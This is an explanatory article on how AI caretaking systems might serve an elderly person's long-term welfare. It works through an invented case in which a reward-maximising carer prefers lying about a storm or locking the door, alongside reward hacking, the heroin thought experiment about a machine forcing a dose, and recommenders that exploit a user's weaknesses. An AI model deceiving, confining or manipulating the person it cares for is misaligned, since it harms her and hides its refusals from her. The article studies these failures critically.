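# AI caretaking systems: serving a person's long-term welfare without deceiving or confining her

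## What is an AI caretaking system, and why would it deceive or confine anyone?

An AI caretaking system is an AI system that looks after one person over months or years and can act on her surroundings as well as talk to her. It may chat with her, remind her of meals and appointments, watch for falls, and control her front door, her medicines or her calls. Its job is to serve her long-term welfare, meaning how well her life goes over years rather than how she feels this evening or what she picks when offered a choice. The topic belongs partly to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want and value, and partly to the much older ethics of looking after children, patients and the elderly. The central difficulty is that if a system's goal is to keep someone comfortable and safe, lying to her and locking her in can be the easiest ways to reach it.

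Parts of such a system already exist. Berlinger (2026), in *Building a Companion*, describes ElliQ, a robot that Intuition Robotics designed as a companion for isolated older people who live alone. Such robots run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and interact through speech, light and movement. Much of the demand comes from a shortage of human carers. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, notes that in 2018 the Japanese government predicted a shortfall of 370,000 caregivers by 2025 and had already spent over $300 million on research into care robots. General-purpose assistants may also become companions. *The Code That Binds Us*, a paper on how people relate to these assistants, anticipates a shift from separate tasks to ongoing relationships in which users grow attached to the technology.

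Most of the argument can be made with one invented case. Ruth is 81, lives alone with early memory loss, and likes to go out for a walk at night. A caretaking system controls her pill dispenser, front door and phone.

### Rewards, policies and the night walk

Engineers often describe a system like Ruth's in the terms of reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The reward function is the rule that gives out the numbers: for each situation and action, it returns a score. A policy is a complete rule for acting, one that fixes what the system does in every situation it might meet. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total

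$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, $r$ is the reward function, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. That last number matters more here than it does in a board game. If one step is one night and $\gamma$ is 0.95, a harm ninety nights away counts for about 1% of the same harm tonight, so the long term barely enters the sum, however carefully somebody wrote the reward function.

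This example covers a single night and uses invented numbers. Staying in, calm and unhurt, scores 0. A walk is worth 2 to Ruth, but it carries a 1 in 100 risk of a fall, which subtracts 300. If the system locks the door, she is distressed, which subtracts 0.5. If it falsely tells her that there is a storm outside, she takes her coat off and stays in calmly, which scores 0.

| What the system does | Benefit to Ruth | Expected cost | Score |
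|---|---|---|---|
| Lets her go for the walk | 2 | 300 × 1/100 = 3 | −1 |
| Locks the door | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Tells her falsely that there is a storm | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lie scores highest and the locked door scores second. This involves no malice, and it can happen even if nobody at the manufacturer ever thought about storms. The reward function includes Ruth's enjoyment, distress and injuries, but not whether she believes true things or can leave her own house, so sacrificing either of those does not in itself lower a policy's score.

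The obvious fix is to subtract a penalty $d$ for each lie. Once $d$ exceeds 0.5, the storm story scores lower than locking the door, so the system locks the door instead. It chooses the walk only when the penalties for lying and locking are each greater than 1. A designer who penalizes only deception can therefore stop the lies and still end up with a system that confines people.

The result also depends on the risk of a fall and on which actions are available. At a risk of 1 in 150, the walk scores the same as the lie, and at any lower risk it scores higher, so a modest error in the estimate of how often Ruth falls would reverse the ranking. Suppose the system can also ring a neighbour who is willing to come along, and that company cuts the risk to 1 in 1,000. The walk then scores 2 − 0.3 = 1.7, more than any other option. Care by machine therefore need not involve deception or confinement,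 but when honest help is scarce or expensive, an objective made of comfort and safety alone gives the system no reason to insist on it.

Deception is causing someone to believe something false in order to bring about some result. Confinement is restricting where a person can go, whom she can reach or whether she can leave an arrangement, by locks or by subtler means (the law has its own tests for confinement). The storm story is both by these definitions, since it keeps Ruth indoors about as well as the bolt does. It is also a realistic example. In *The use of deception in dementia-care robots*, Cox (2023) asks whether robots should tell "white lies" to limit emotional distress.

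### Where the numbers come from

The reward function has to come from somewhere, and writing one by hand is notoriously hard. Christian describes a program that Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, was training in 2016 to play a boat-racing game. Amodei could not easily encode a boat's place in the race, so he rewarded points scored in the game. The program learned to leave the track and circle indefinitely in a harbour where bonus items kept reappearing. Ruth's storm is the same sort of accident, because the score went up without any improvement in what it stood for.

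The usual response is value learning, in which the machine infers what a person wants instead of taking a fixed goal from its designers. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes someone's behavior and infers the reward function that she appears to be pursuing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people pick the better of two outputs, and their picks train a model that assigns the rewards. In a 2017 project, DeepMind and OpenAI used a few hundred comparisons, made over about an hour, to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement that is hard to specify in numbers or demonstrate with a joystick. OpenAI later applied the method to text and used it to train ChatGPT.

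Both methods infer what a person prefers from her choices, on the assumption that she chooses what she prefers. Economists call a preference inferred this way a revealed preference. This approach is good enough for a backflip, but Christian points out that with a compulsive gambler it makes the machine an enabler. Ruth's choices may not reflect what she prefers on nights when she has forgotten that the pavement is icy.

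### What "good for Ruth" could mean

Even if the measurement problem were solved, the question of what to measure would remain. Philosophers generally sort the answers into three accounts of welfare.

Hedonism holds that a life goes better the more pleasure and the less suffering it contains. On this view, the zero in the bottom row of the table is nearly right. If Ruth enjoys her tea and never discovers the lie, she has lost only whatever pleasure the walk would have brought beyond the tea, and she has avoided the risk. A hedonist can still object that lies get discovered, or that a woman who never goes out will be miserable by spring, but these are predictions about how she will feel, and they may be false in a particular case.

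The desire account holds that a life goes well when the person gets what she wants. People want things to be so, not merely to feel as though they were. If Ruth wants to know what is going on outside her front door, the storm story frustrates that desire even if she never finds out. But some desires rest on mistakes, so most defenders of the account appeal instead to what a person would want if she were informed and thinking clearly. This helps with the ice, but it also allows the carer to discount what Ruth is actually asking for.

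Objective-list accounts hold that some things are good for a person whether or not she enjoys or wants them, such as knowledge, friendship, achievement and running her own life. On these accounts, deceiving or confining her harms her directly, because it deprives her of knowledge or of control over her life. The usual objection is that someone other than Ruth will probably decide what goes on the list.

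Researchers study flourishing without first settling this dispute. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), which sets out a programme for AI that supports good lives as well as avoiding harm, adopts a broad notion of flourishing that includes health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships. This mixes all three accounts, which is sensible for a survey, but it does not settle what to do at Ruth's door, where life satisfaction and physical health conflict and somebody has to decide how much weight to give each.

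Setting it on her behalf is the start of paternalism, which is interfering with a person's choice for her own good. Paternalism is soft when her choice is uninformed or impaired, and hard when her choice is informed and unimpaired. If Ruth has forgotten the ice, stopping her at the door to mention it is a very mild form of soft paternalism. If she remembers the ice and wants her walk anyway, keeping her in is hard paternalism. With early memory loss, the system might face the first situation one day and the second the next. The storm story is unusual because it appears to leave her free to choose while ensuring that her choice is uninformed.

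People's intuitions about paternalism also shift with the age of the person being cared for, and not obviously for good reasons. A post on the blog of the Uehiro Oxford Institute describes an imaginary digital assistant that tells you to put the wine back in the fridge and go to bed, or it will notify your family and your doctor. Most readers would find this intolerable. The post then raises the question of whether they would feel the same if the drinker were eighty.

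Laukkonen and colleagues emphasise who sets the goal. In what they call consented guidance, a person authorises a system to bring her immediate actions into line with her own higher-order goals. The alternative is for the system to define or enforce those goals for her. This distinction is useful, and consented guidance would cover Ruth if she had said last year, "Talk me out of it if it's icy." The distinction is harder to apply when she no longer remembers saying so and tonight says the opposite.

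### The worry before there were machines to worry about

Fiction writers saw much of this early. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in small rooms while a worldwide Machine feeds them, doses them and connects their calls. Christian picks out the detail that matters most here, which is that the Machine's society examines infants at birth and kills the unusually strong ones, on the grounds that they would have longed for trees and rivers and been unhappy. This practice would raise average contentment by removing the people expected to be unhappy.

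Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) is closer to Ruth's case. Its robots are instructed to serve people, obey them and guard them from harm. They take over every activity that might hurt someone, and when people are miserable as a result, the robots operate on their brains. The robots are following their instructions, without rebellion or malfunction, but they put guarding people ahead of obeying them whenever the two conflict.

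Ray Bradbury's "The Veldt" (1950) describes the opposite failure. The Hadleys' automated house ties the children's shoes and turns whatever they imagine into scenery on the nursery walls. It refuses them nothing, and they come to imagine lions feeding. A rule that the machine must always do as people ask would have prevented the disaster in Williamson's story but not the one in Bradbury's.

### Care that makes itself unnecessary, and care that says no

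Christian draws two requirements from these stories and admits that they are in tension. First, care must include "empowering people to care for each other, and also to no longer need care," which Forster's Machine does not do at all. Second, a carer must sometimes refuse a person or keep her from something she is trying to get.

The essay offers four possible grounds for refusing, and Christian does not choose among them. A designer's choice matters because they do not all support the same decision about Ruth. The carer may have preferences that override hers; for a commercial system, these would be the preferences of the company, the state or whoever rated its training examples. It may act for her future self, who will be grateful, though a future Ruth with worse memory loss may have no view of tonight. It may put her higher purposes ahead of her passing ones, which favours the walk if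 she cares most about living as she always has. Or it may rely on an objective notion of what is good for her, which restarts the argument about the list.

On the first requirement, Christian concedes that late-life care cannot end in independence as parenting does, but asks that it keep something of that spirit where possible. For Ruth this might mean a system that helps her remember the ice for herself, or helps her stay in touch with the neighbour. On the second, the everyday examples are all open refusals. A child whose parent says no knows she has been refused, so she can protest, argue or ask again tomorrow. The storm story hides the refusal from Ruth, so she cannot contest it. Permission to say no therefore does not include permission to lie, and a system with only the first could use only the lock, the conversation or the neighbour.

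Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, argues that dependence on AI could weaken people's capacity to care about anything. He thinks this would be a deeper loss than the enfeeblement the computer scientist Stuart Russell has warned of, in which people who leave everything to machines gradually lose the knowledge they need to run their own civilisation. Rousse treats caring as a set of skills that need practice, including being struck by what matters, putting it into words and committing to it without guarantees. He argues that current AI systems mostly cater to people by giving them what they ask for, whereas a caring system would leave them occasions to use those skills. On this view, Ruth's nightly walk is worth more than the 2 points of enjoyment in the table because it is one of the things she still sets out to do. The argument is philosophical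 and includes no measurements, so how fast these skills fade and whether a machine could slow the loss remain open questions.

### The maternal proposal

The best-known recent proposal for making machines care is that of Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he suggested giving AI systems "maternal instincts". Rogelberg (2025) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* that Hinton expects any capable AI agent to acquire two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. The only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother. Hinton was thinking about human survival rather than home care, but the relationship he chose is a caretaking one, and he admitted that he did not know how to build it.

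Fei-Fei Li, another prominent AI researcher and a friend of Hinton's, disagreed with him the next day at the same conference. *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive* quotes her calling his idea "the wrong way to frame it" and asking instead for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Her objection is especially strong for someone like Ruth, who has had settled views about how to live for sixty years. Nobody thinks that a mother wrongs a baby by putting a gate across the stairs, because the baby has no such views yet and will outgrow the gate. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* quotes a slide from a later talk by Hinton, in which the maternal AI wants people to be happy and to realise "their full but rather limited potential". That goal goes beyond comfort and safety, but it still leaves the AI to judge where people's limits are.

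It is also unclear whether anyone can build such a system. In November 2025 an interviewer asked Hinton whether work on the idea had begun, and he replied, "Not really." *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026), a preprint that reports this exchange, makes a start in a toy world where simulated people get thirsty and the water is sometimes poisoned. Balogh first proves that if a learner's objective and inputs do not depend on what happens to the other person, relabeling which outcomes are harmful does not change what it learns. This theorem formalizes the table's missing entry. Concern for the other person has to come from outside the learner's own reward, and Balogh supplies it as a fixed vocabulary of harm, plus a veto that blocks any action with too low a grade whenever a better one is available. The veto has to be absolute because, if poor grades only reduced an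 action's value, a large enough reward for the machine's own task would outweigh them.

The veto worked in the trials, with no avoidable harm in 486 episodes, but the trial world was small enough for the machine's model of it to be correct. The veto guards only against outcomes that the vocabulary lists as bad. In the water world, a poisoning is graded 0, a request not served in time is graded 0.2, and every other outcome is graded 1. If Ruth's list covered falls and missed pills, but not whether she is told the truth or is free to leave, the storm story would also get a 1.

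## Why can it not learn what a person wants from what she does?

A list of harms written in advance will have gaps, and the system cannot fill them just by watching what Ruth does. Watching works well for small matters, such as when she takes her tea. It fails as a general way to learn what matters to her, because her behaviour comes from both her wants and her mistakes, and even a complete record of it does not show which is which.

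### From shopping to reward functions

Economists faced this problem before engineers did. Paul Samuelson developed the theory of revealed preference in the 1930s and 1940s. If Ruth's purchases are consistent, an economist can use them to infer a ranking of her preferences and predict what she would buy at prices she has never faced. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) explains why a record of behaviour cannot replace such a ranking. Forecasting the effect of a new tax on trading requires knowing what investors want from trading, not only how they trade today.

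Inferring what a person wants from what she does assumes that people choose what they prefer, which is not always true. If Ruth takes the smaller slice of cake to be polite to a guest, a system that relies on this assumption could wrongly conclude that she prefers small slices. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) argues, citing a 1973 critique by the economist Amartya Sen, that it may be impossible to infer preferences reliably from behaviour without controversial assumptions about human rationality.

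Inverse reinforcement learning, the machine form of the same idea, looks for a reward function under which a person's recorded actions would be the best ones available to her. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which compares the method with its counterpart in economics, quotes the two motives Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave for it in 2000. They hoped to model how people and animals learn, and to give a machine a reward function that would help it act well.

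Even if a person never made a mistake, her choices would not settle what she wants. A reward function that gives zero to everything makes all behaviour optimal, so it fits whatever Ruth does, and so do many less trivial functions. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy. Better data can remove some of it. Rolland and colleagues prove that if two people share a reward function but live in sufficiently different environments, or differ in patience, an observer can sometimes recover the function up to a constant. They also prove that no number of people is enough when the situation includes something that nobody's actions affect, such as the weather. Adding a large bonus for every sunny day to the reward function would change nobody's behaviour, because nobody can control the weather. Ruth's choices could therefore show what she likes to do in winter without showing whether she is miserable all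 winter.

### One habit, three explanations

Since people plainly do not choose perfectly, most methods add noise. The usual rule makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its value:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta V(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta V(b)}}$$

Here $V(a)$ is what action $a$ is worth to the person, and $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, and when $\beta$ is large she almost always chooses the best option. This is a model of rationality, a generous assumption about how wants turn into actions. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes the standard approach as assuming that the person's policy is optimal, apart from noise, for the world as it really is, which already excludes a woman who has forgotten that the pavement is icy.

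Now suppose that Ruth buys something from a television shopping channel on 80% of nights. Let not buying be worth 0 and buying be worth $v$. Then

$$\frac{e^{\beta v}}{1+e^{\beta v}} = 0.8, \quad\text{so}\quad \beta v = \ln 4 \approx 1.39.$$

The data determine only the product of $\beta$ and $v$. Suppose also that each parcel leaves her short of money for heating, a loss of 5 points that she does not think of when she orders.

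| $\beta$ | Worth of a purchase to Ruth | What she is like | Net effect of a purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.39 | Mildly enjoys buying and chooses fairly reliably | −3.61 |
| 0.1 | +13.9 | Loves buying but chooses erratically | +8.9 |
| −1 | −1.39 | Tends to pick whatever is worse for her | −6.39 |

All three rows predict purchases on exactly 80% of nights. A system would leave the television alone if it believed the middle row, but would try to stop her if it believed either of the others.

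Another year of watching would make the 80% estimate more precise but would not change the table. Watching other choices helps a little. If Ruth goes for her walk on 60% of the nights when she could, then $\beta$ times the value of the walk is about 0.41, and a purchase is worth about 3.4 times as much to her as a walk. This comparison assumes that $\beta$ is the same for both decisions, which is doubtful if she walks at eight and shops at midnight. It also assumes that $\beta$ is positive. If $\beta$ is −1, the purchase is 3.4 times as bad as the walk. Almost everyone who uses the rule assumes that $\beta$ is not negative, and they are surely right about most people, but they did not infer this from the choices.

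### Why the simplest explanation does not help

This problem does not depend on the exponential formula. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an observer who already knows a person's whole policy, including what she would do in situations that have never come up, so more data cannot help. The paper splits the policy into a reward function $R$, which represents what she wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into actions and contains all her biases. A pair is compatible with her policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

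Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner makes the pair compatible. The proof uses a planner that outputs Ruth's actual policy no matter which reward function goes in. So everything Ruth does is compatible with her wanting anything at all, if the account of how she pursues it is strange enough.

Scientists face this sort of thing all the time, since infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, and they cope by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to argue that this fails here. They measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Three absurd accounts of Ruth then come out among the simplest:

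- She wants nothing, and merely runs through her routine.
- She wants exactly what she does at each moment, and always succeeds.
- She wants the opposite of what she does at each moment, and always fails.

Each of these accounts can be written as a program that reproduces her behaviour, plus a line or two. No account that fits her behaviour can be much shorter, because running its planner on its reward function also reproduces that behaviour. A sensible account would have to add which of her actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is, which makes it longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but label it a conjecture. The whole comparison also depends on using a reasonable programming language.

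The reversal argument is harder to answer. Any sensible account of a person's behaviour includes her wants and a planner that turns them into actions. Reversing the sign of both leaves the behaviour the same and makes the program hardly any longer. A preference for simplicity therefore gives a system no reason to think that Ruth wants to be warm, rather than that she wants to be cold and acts against her own wants.

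No manufacturer would ship the reversed account, and people judge one another's wants all day without much trouble. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share "normative assumptions" that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives the example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and is not having a good time. Such assumptions rule out the absurd accounts, but they help much less with the shopping channel, where Ruth's daughter may see loneliness and Ruth may see a hobby. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that judgements of what is rational differ between cultures and between people, and that a person's account of her own values can shift with the order of the questions.

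Knowing how somebody reaches a decision could also help. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have read his confidence as a sign that he holds the better hand. Her call and her policy for that hand are the same either way, but her reasoning is different. Nobody can inspect Ruth's reasoning directly. She can be asked about it, though what people say they want also has weaknesses as evidence.

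### The heroin model

Armstrong used a thought experiment called *Heroin model* to describe the danger of assuming that people are more rational than they are. In it, a machine tries to serve a person's preferences, which it treats as fixed facts to discover.

1. The machine can either force a dose of heroin on a person or leave her alone. She then responds in one of five ways, from strongly seeking heroin to strongly avoiding it.
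2. In fact, she would seek it desperately after a forced dose and would moderately avoid it otherwise. The machine does not know this yet.
3. It considers simple accounts of her wants, such as "she dislikes heroin", and compound ones that depend on what has happened, such as "she craves heroin if someone has forced it on her and mildly dislikes it if not". It starts with more belief in the simple accounts and a hint from its designers that heroin is bad. It also assumes that she is rational, so that whatever she does shows what she wants.
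4. On these beliefs, forcing the dose looks harmful, and the machine leaves her alone.
5. Now let it learn, before it acts, exactly how people behave in both cases. Only the compound account fits.
6. It compares the two branches. After a forced dose she would have a strong desire for heroin, which heroin satisfies. Without the dose she would have a mild wish to avoid heroin, which she would also get. The strong desire counts for more, so the machine forces the dose.

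The machine behaved better when it had less information. Its predictions in step 6 are correct, and the problem is the assumption of rationality in step 3. Most people would say that the dose overwrites what she wanted, so her craving afterwards is not evidence of what she wanted before. But the machine cannot learn this by observing her, because any behaviour looks rational if it attributes a complicated enough set of wants to her.

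A commenter on the post raised a serious objection. The compound account could be changed by subtracting 1,000 from the value of everything that happens after a forced dose. The person would behave the same way under either version, because she never decides whether the machine forces the dose on her, and all her options after a forced dose lose the same amount. Yet a machine using the changed version would leave her alone. Her behaviour alone therefore does not lead to the forced dose, and the outcome depends on which version the machine gave a higher probability at the start.

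Armstrong answered that one has to put utility functions on a common scale before comparing them. He said he had originally imagined a machine that estimated the size of a reward from how hard people pursued it, so that desperate seeking would be evidence of a large reward. The commenter asked why the desperation was not evidence that going without heroin had become terrible, and the two did not reach agreement.

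The objection defeats the claim that such a machine must force the dose. But it does little to protect the patient, because the decision now depends on a number that no observation of her could correct. As with the sunny-day bonus, a branch she does not control can have any value without affecting what she does. The commenter suggested checking whether she tries to cause or prevent the event, and treating the branches as equally good if she does neither. That would protect someone who can see the syringe, but Ruth's system controls a pill dispenser and could give her a sedative without her knowledge, so she would not try to prevent it.

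The same error can occur without a drug. *When the AI closes a door, it opens a window* (Armstrong, 2017) describes a person who values a shut window at 2 and an open one at 1. A video about mountain climbing would make her long for fresh air and value the open window at 4, so a machine that maximises her satisfaction recommends the video. If the machine's theory is that people make no errors, then by that theory it has not manipulated her, because she now wants the window open and says so. Other theories of her biases fit her behaviour equally well, including one in which she wanted the window open all along.

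### Preferences that a carer should not simply serve

Suppose some method did recover Ruth's preferences from her choices. Gabriel asks why a machine should then treat them as authoritative. He grants that the machine has access to this evidence and can respond to it in real time, without waiting for instructions. But he describes three problems with the approach.

People sometimes want things that harm them. They may not know about the harm, they may be addicted, or they may care far too little about the future. Any of these could explain Ruth's parcels.

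People also have preferences about how others live, and some of these are malicious. If Ruth dislikes her grandson's boyfriend, a system that controls her phone could satisfy that preference by deleting his messages, but this could also harm him and her grandson.

Finally, preferences adapt to circumstances. Gabriel quotes Sen's observation that someone with few opportunities and little hope "may be more easily reconciled to deprivations" than a more fortunate person. This matters a great deal for a system that can lock a door. If it keeps Ruth in every night for three months, she may stop reaching for her coat. A system that learns from behaviour would then record that she prefers to stay at home, and so treat an effect of her confinement as evidence in favour of it.

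Gabriel adds that, in practice, choices provide information only about situations people actually meet. Emergencies are rare, so Ruth's past behaviour may give no evidence of whether she would want an ambulance called against her stated wishes, yet emergencies are when the system most needs that evidence.

### Modelling the mistakes

The best reply to this is that people's mistakes follow patterns, which a machine can include in its model. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, modelled false beliefs and temptation this way. They begin with a man who smokes every day but wishes he could quit. A model that treats his errors as random noise will predict his smoking very well but infer that he values it.

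Their model keeps the exponential choice rule, but the person now acts on her beliefs, which may be wrong, and discounts a reward $d$ steps away by a factor of $1/(1+kd)$, where a larger $k$ means more impatience. This hyperbolic discounting can reverse her preferences as rewards get closer. With $k = 1$ and one-day steps, she takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. On day 30, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

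Evans and colleagues simulated such people in a small grid of streets with a vegetarian cafe and two branches of a donut shop. Alice does not foresee her own reversals. She sets off for the cafe by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and goes in. Beth has the same tastes but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The program works backwards from the route to a joint estimate of tastes, beliefs, impatience and noise. In one test, the same person ate donuts twice and reached the cafe once, by the long way round. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the cafe, whereas under a model that left out temptation, the estimate was that she preferred donuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% also thought she preferred the cafe.

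This improves on counting choices because it shows which observations are useful. If Ruth asks the neighbour to take the television remote home with him on Sundays, that is a detour like Beth's, and it is better evidence about her shopping than another week of parcels would be. The model can also distinguish between explanations that call for different help. Ruth needs a reminder if she orders slippers because she has forgotten the pair that came on Tuesday, but she may want a barrier if she orders them because she cannot resist.

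But 0.59 is not much better than a coin toss, and the method gets that far only because its designers supplied a short list of possible mistakes. If Ruth's real reason is not on the list (perhaps she likes talking to the person who takes the order), the program will divide the probability among the wrong explanations. The model also assumes that a person's real preference is the one she has when she discounts nothing. This favours what Ruth wants when she plans over what she wants when she is tempted. That may well be right, but it is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann say somebody has to make. Evans and colleagues tested their program against human judgement, so agreement shows that the program makes the same assumptions people do, not that those assumptions are correct.

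*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves that, under certain conditions, an observer can identify a person's exact preferences from single yes-or-no decisions made under uncertainty, even if she decides suboptimally. Suppose Ruth feels dizzy and wonders whether to ring her daughter. When the danger is obvious, everyone rings, so an observer learns nothing about her preferences from the call. But if she chooses carefully and rings whenever she thinks there is at least a 10% chance of something serious, she is treating a missed emergency as nine times as bad as a false alarm. The observer still needs to know what chance she thought there was, and early memory loss makes that harder to guess.

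*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) drops the assumption that the person already knows what she likes. It considers someone who is still finding out, such as a viewer who tries many kinds of film before settling on thrillers. If we assume only that her average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, an observer can learn which option is best for her but has no general guarantee of learning how much she values the rest. If she also follows the exponential rule and her estimates converge on the truth, the observer can recover the values by counting how often she picks each option and solving for the values that would produce those frequencies. This calculation gave 1.39 for the shopping channel. It works because it takes $\beta$ as known and fixes the total of all the values in advance. It also requires that the person's errors fade with experience,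 and Ruth's may grow.

### Reading motives from a screen

A list of biases may be unnecessary if a language model can suggest the motives itself, drawing on the vast amount of writing it has absorbed about why people do things. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that captures a person's computer screen for at least four days. One model turns the screenshots into plain observations. Another groups observations that conflict or recur, proposes a motive for each group, and repeats the process across days. The results read as perceptive, such as the comment that one participant's productivity tools "signal an intent to work but do not always direct behavior".

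Nine participants rated statements from this system and from an earlier one that sticks closer to the facts, on a scale from −3 to 3. They rated the new statements much more revealing of who they were (1.17 against −0.37) and somewhat less accurate (1.30 against 1.72), though the difference in accuracy could be chance. In a separate test, 12 people thought that an assistant using the inferred motives proposed actions that met their underlying needs better than an ordinary assistant's did (4.60 against 3.84 out of 7), with no loss of immediate usefulness.

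These samples were small, and participants could read the statements and object to them, as some did. The system told one man that cooking with friends was in tension with his research and implied that this was bad for him. He agreed there was a tension but didn't think it was a problem. The system observed another participant only during her spring break, and she did not recognise herself in its description. Zhao and colleagues report both as limitations, along with the system's tendency to overinterpret.

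The method is still subject to Armstrong and Mindermann's result. It takes its normative assumptions from the language model, where nobody has written them down, and then checks them by asking the person. That check is valuable, but a false statement about herself can still seem true to her. The check is also weakest for the people who most need care. Ruth may not remember last week well enough to tell an accurate account of it from a plausible one.

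A good model of a person's mistakes can also be used to exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong simulated systems that recommend one video a day and score a point whenever the user watches to the end. Each video had some features that matched the user's preferences and others, such as cliff-hangers, that exploited her weaknesses. A system that used information about both got her to finish 77% of the videos and left her worse off than if she had done something else, with an average welfare score of about −2.4. A system that chose the video she would like best got her to finish 46% and left her better off, at about +3. These numbers follow from how they set up the simulation, and the harm comes from rewarding finished videos. Still, a company that earned commission on Ruth's parcels could use the model of temptation meant to protect her to choose when to show her the slippers.

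### Testing her instead of watching her

A system that cannot learn what a person wants by watching her might be able to learn it by experiment. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches for a person who learns by trial and error which of several options pays off. Suppose that 30% of Ruth's orders please her, but she misremembers half of the disappointing ones as successes. She will act as if 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 65% of them had pleased her. The paper proves that an observer who sees only actions can never distinguish a person with this kind of fixed distortion from a clear-headed one whose options really are that good. In its simulations, every method of telling the two apart from actions alone was right half the time, no better than guessing. An observer who also saw the outcomes did learn the difference, so a system that noticed whether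 Ruth opened her parcels would be better placed than one that only counted them.

Confirmation bias is more damaging and easier to expose. Someone with this bias discounts disappointments more heavily the surer she is, and she can get stuck on a poor option permanently. The observer can detect the bias by making her favourite option fail repeatedly, because a biased person sticks with it after an unbiased one would have given up. In simulation, 16 forced failures in a row reliably separated the two types. A gentler version, which waits for her to choose the option herself, took 27 rounds. The test can miss a fixed distortion like the misremembered orders, and nobody has shown that it works on people.

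It would also mean sabotaging sixteen of Ruth's orders to find out whether she is thinking clearly. Biechy and colleagues reject this, warning that she would lose trust in the system after so many failures. They want to strictly ban fabricated outcomes and limit experiments to low-stakes settings where the person has consented and can verify the evidence herself. In Ruth's house, that could mean opening the hall cupboard with her and counting the parcels that are still taped shut.

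## What else could tell it what is good for her in the long run?

When the system counts the parcels with Ruth, she can say what she thinks of them, which it cannot learn by watching. It could also ask next week whether she is glad of the slippers, whether she wishes the channel had less of a hold on her, or how her life is going overall. Each answer corrects some fault in judging her welfare by the choices it observes, but the answers also conflict.

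### What she says she wants

A stated preference, unlike a revealed one, is what a person says she wants. The system might ask Ruth over breakfast whether she wants to keep ordering from the shopping channel, and she might say no, she has enough slippers. She answers without much of the temptation she feels when she orders, because no presenter is counting down the last ten pairs.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) measured the gap between what Twitter users engaged with and what they said they wanted. Twitter ordered posts by predicted engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a post or linger on it for two minutes. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that copied the first ten posts the algorithm picked for them. The researchers also collected the ten most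 recent posts from accounts each person followed, shuffled the two sets together, and asked whether the person wanted to see more posts like each one. The posts from followed accounts provided a baseline, since a user who follows angry people will see angry posts under any ranking.

Overall, users rated the algorithm's posts slightly higher than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers spread), but they rated its political posts lower, by 0.18. The algorithm's posts also expressed more anger (by 0.47) and more hostility to the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). Twitter's own experiments had already found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm. So the extra time came with almost no gain in what people said they wanted, and with a loss on political posts. But the small overall difference was in the algorithm's favour,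 so the audit does not show that engagement is worthless as evidence.

Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's twenty or so posts by her own answers and kept the top ten. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, but almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing posts by the other political side. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on her opponents stayed about as common. Similarly, if Ruth's phone put through only the callers she asked for, it might block calls from the daughter who brings up the bank balance.

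The audit captured one moment on an earlier platform, with participants who were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. Later studies have tested related questions rather than repeating it:

- Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, randomly gave active American users an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithm raised engagement, as Twitter's experiments had found, and also moved people's political opinions in a conservative direction.
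- Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who wanted reliable news and often engaged with unreliable sources. The study deliberately excluded four people who showed no such gap, so it cannot say how common the gap is.
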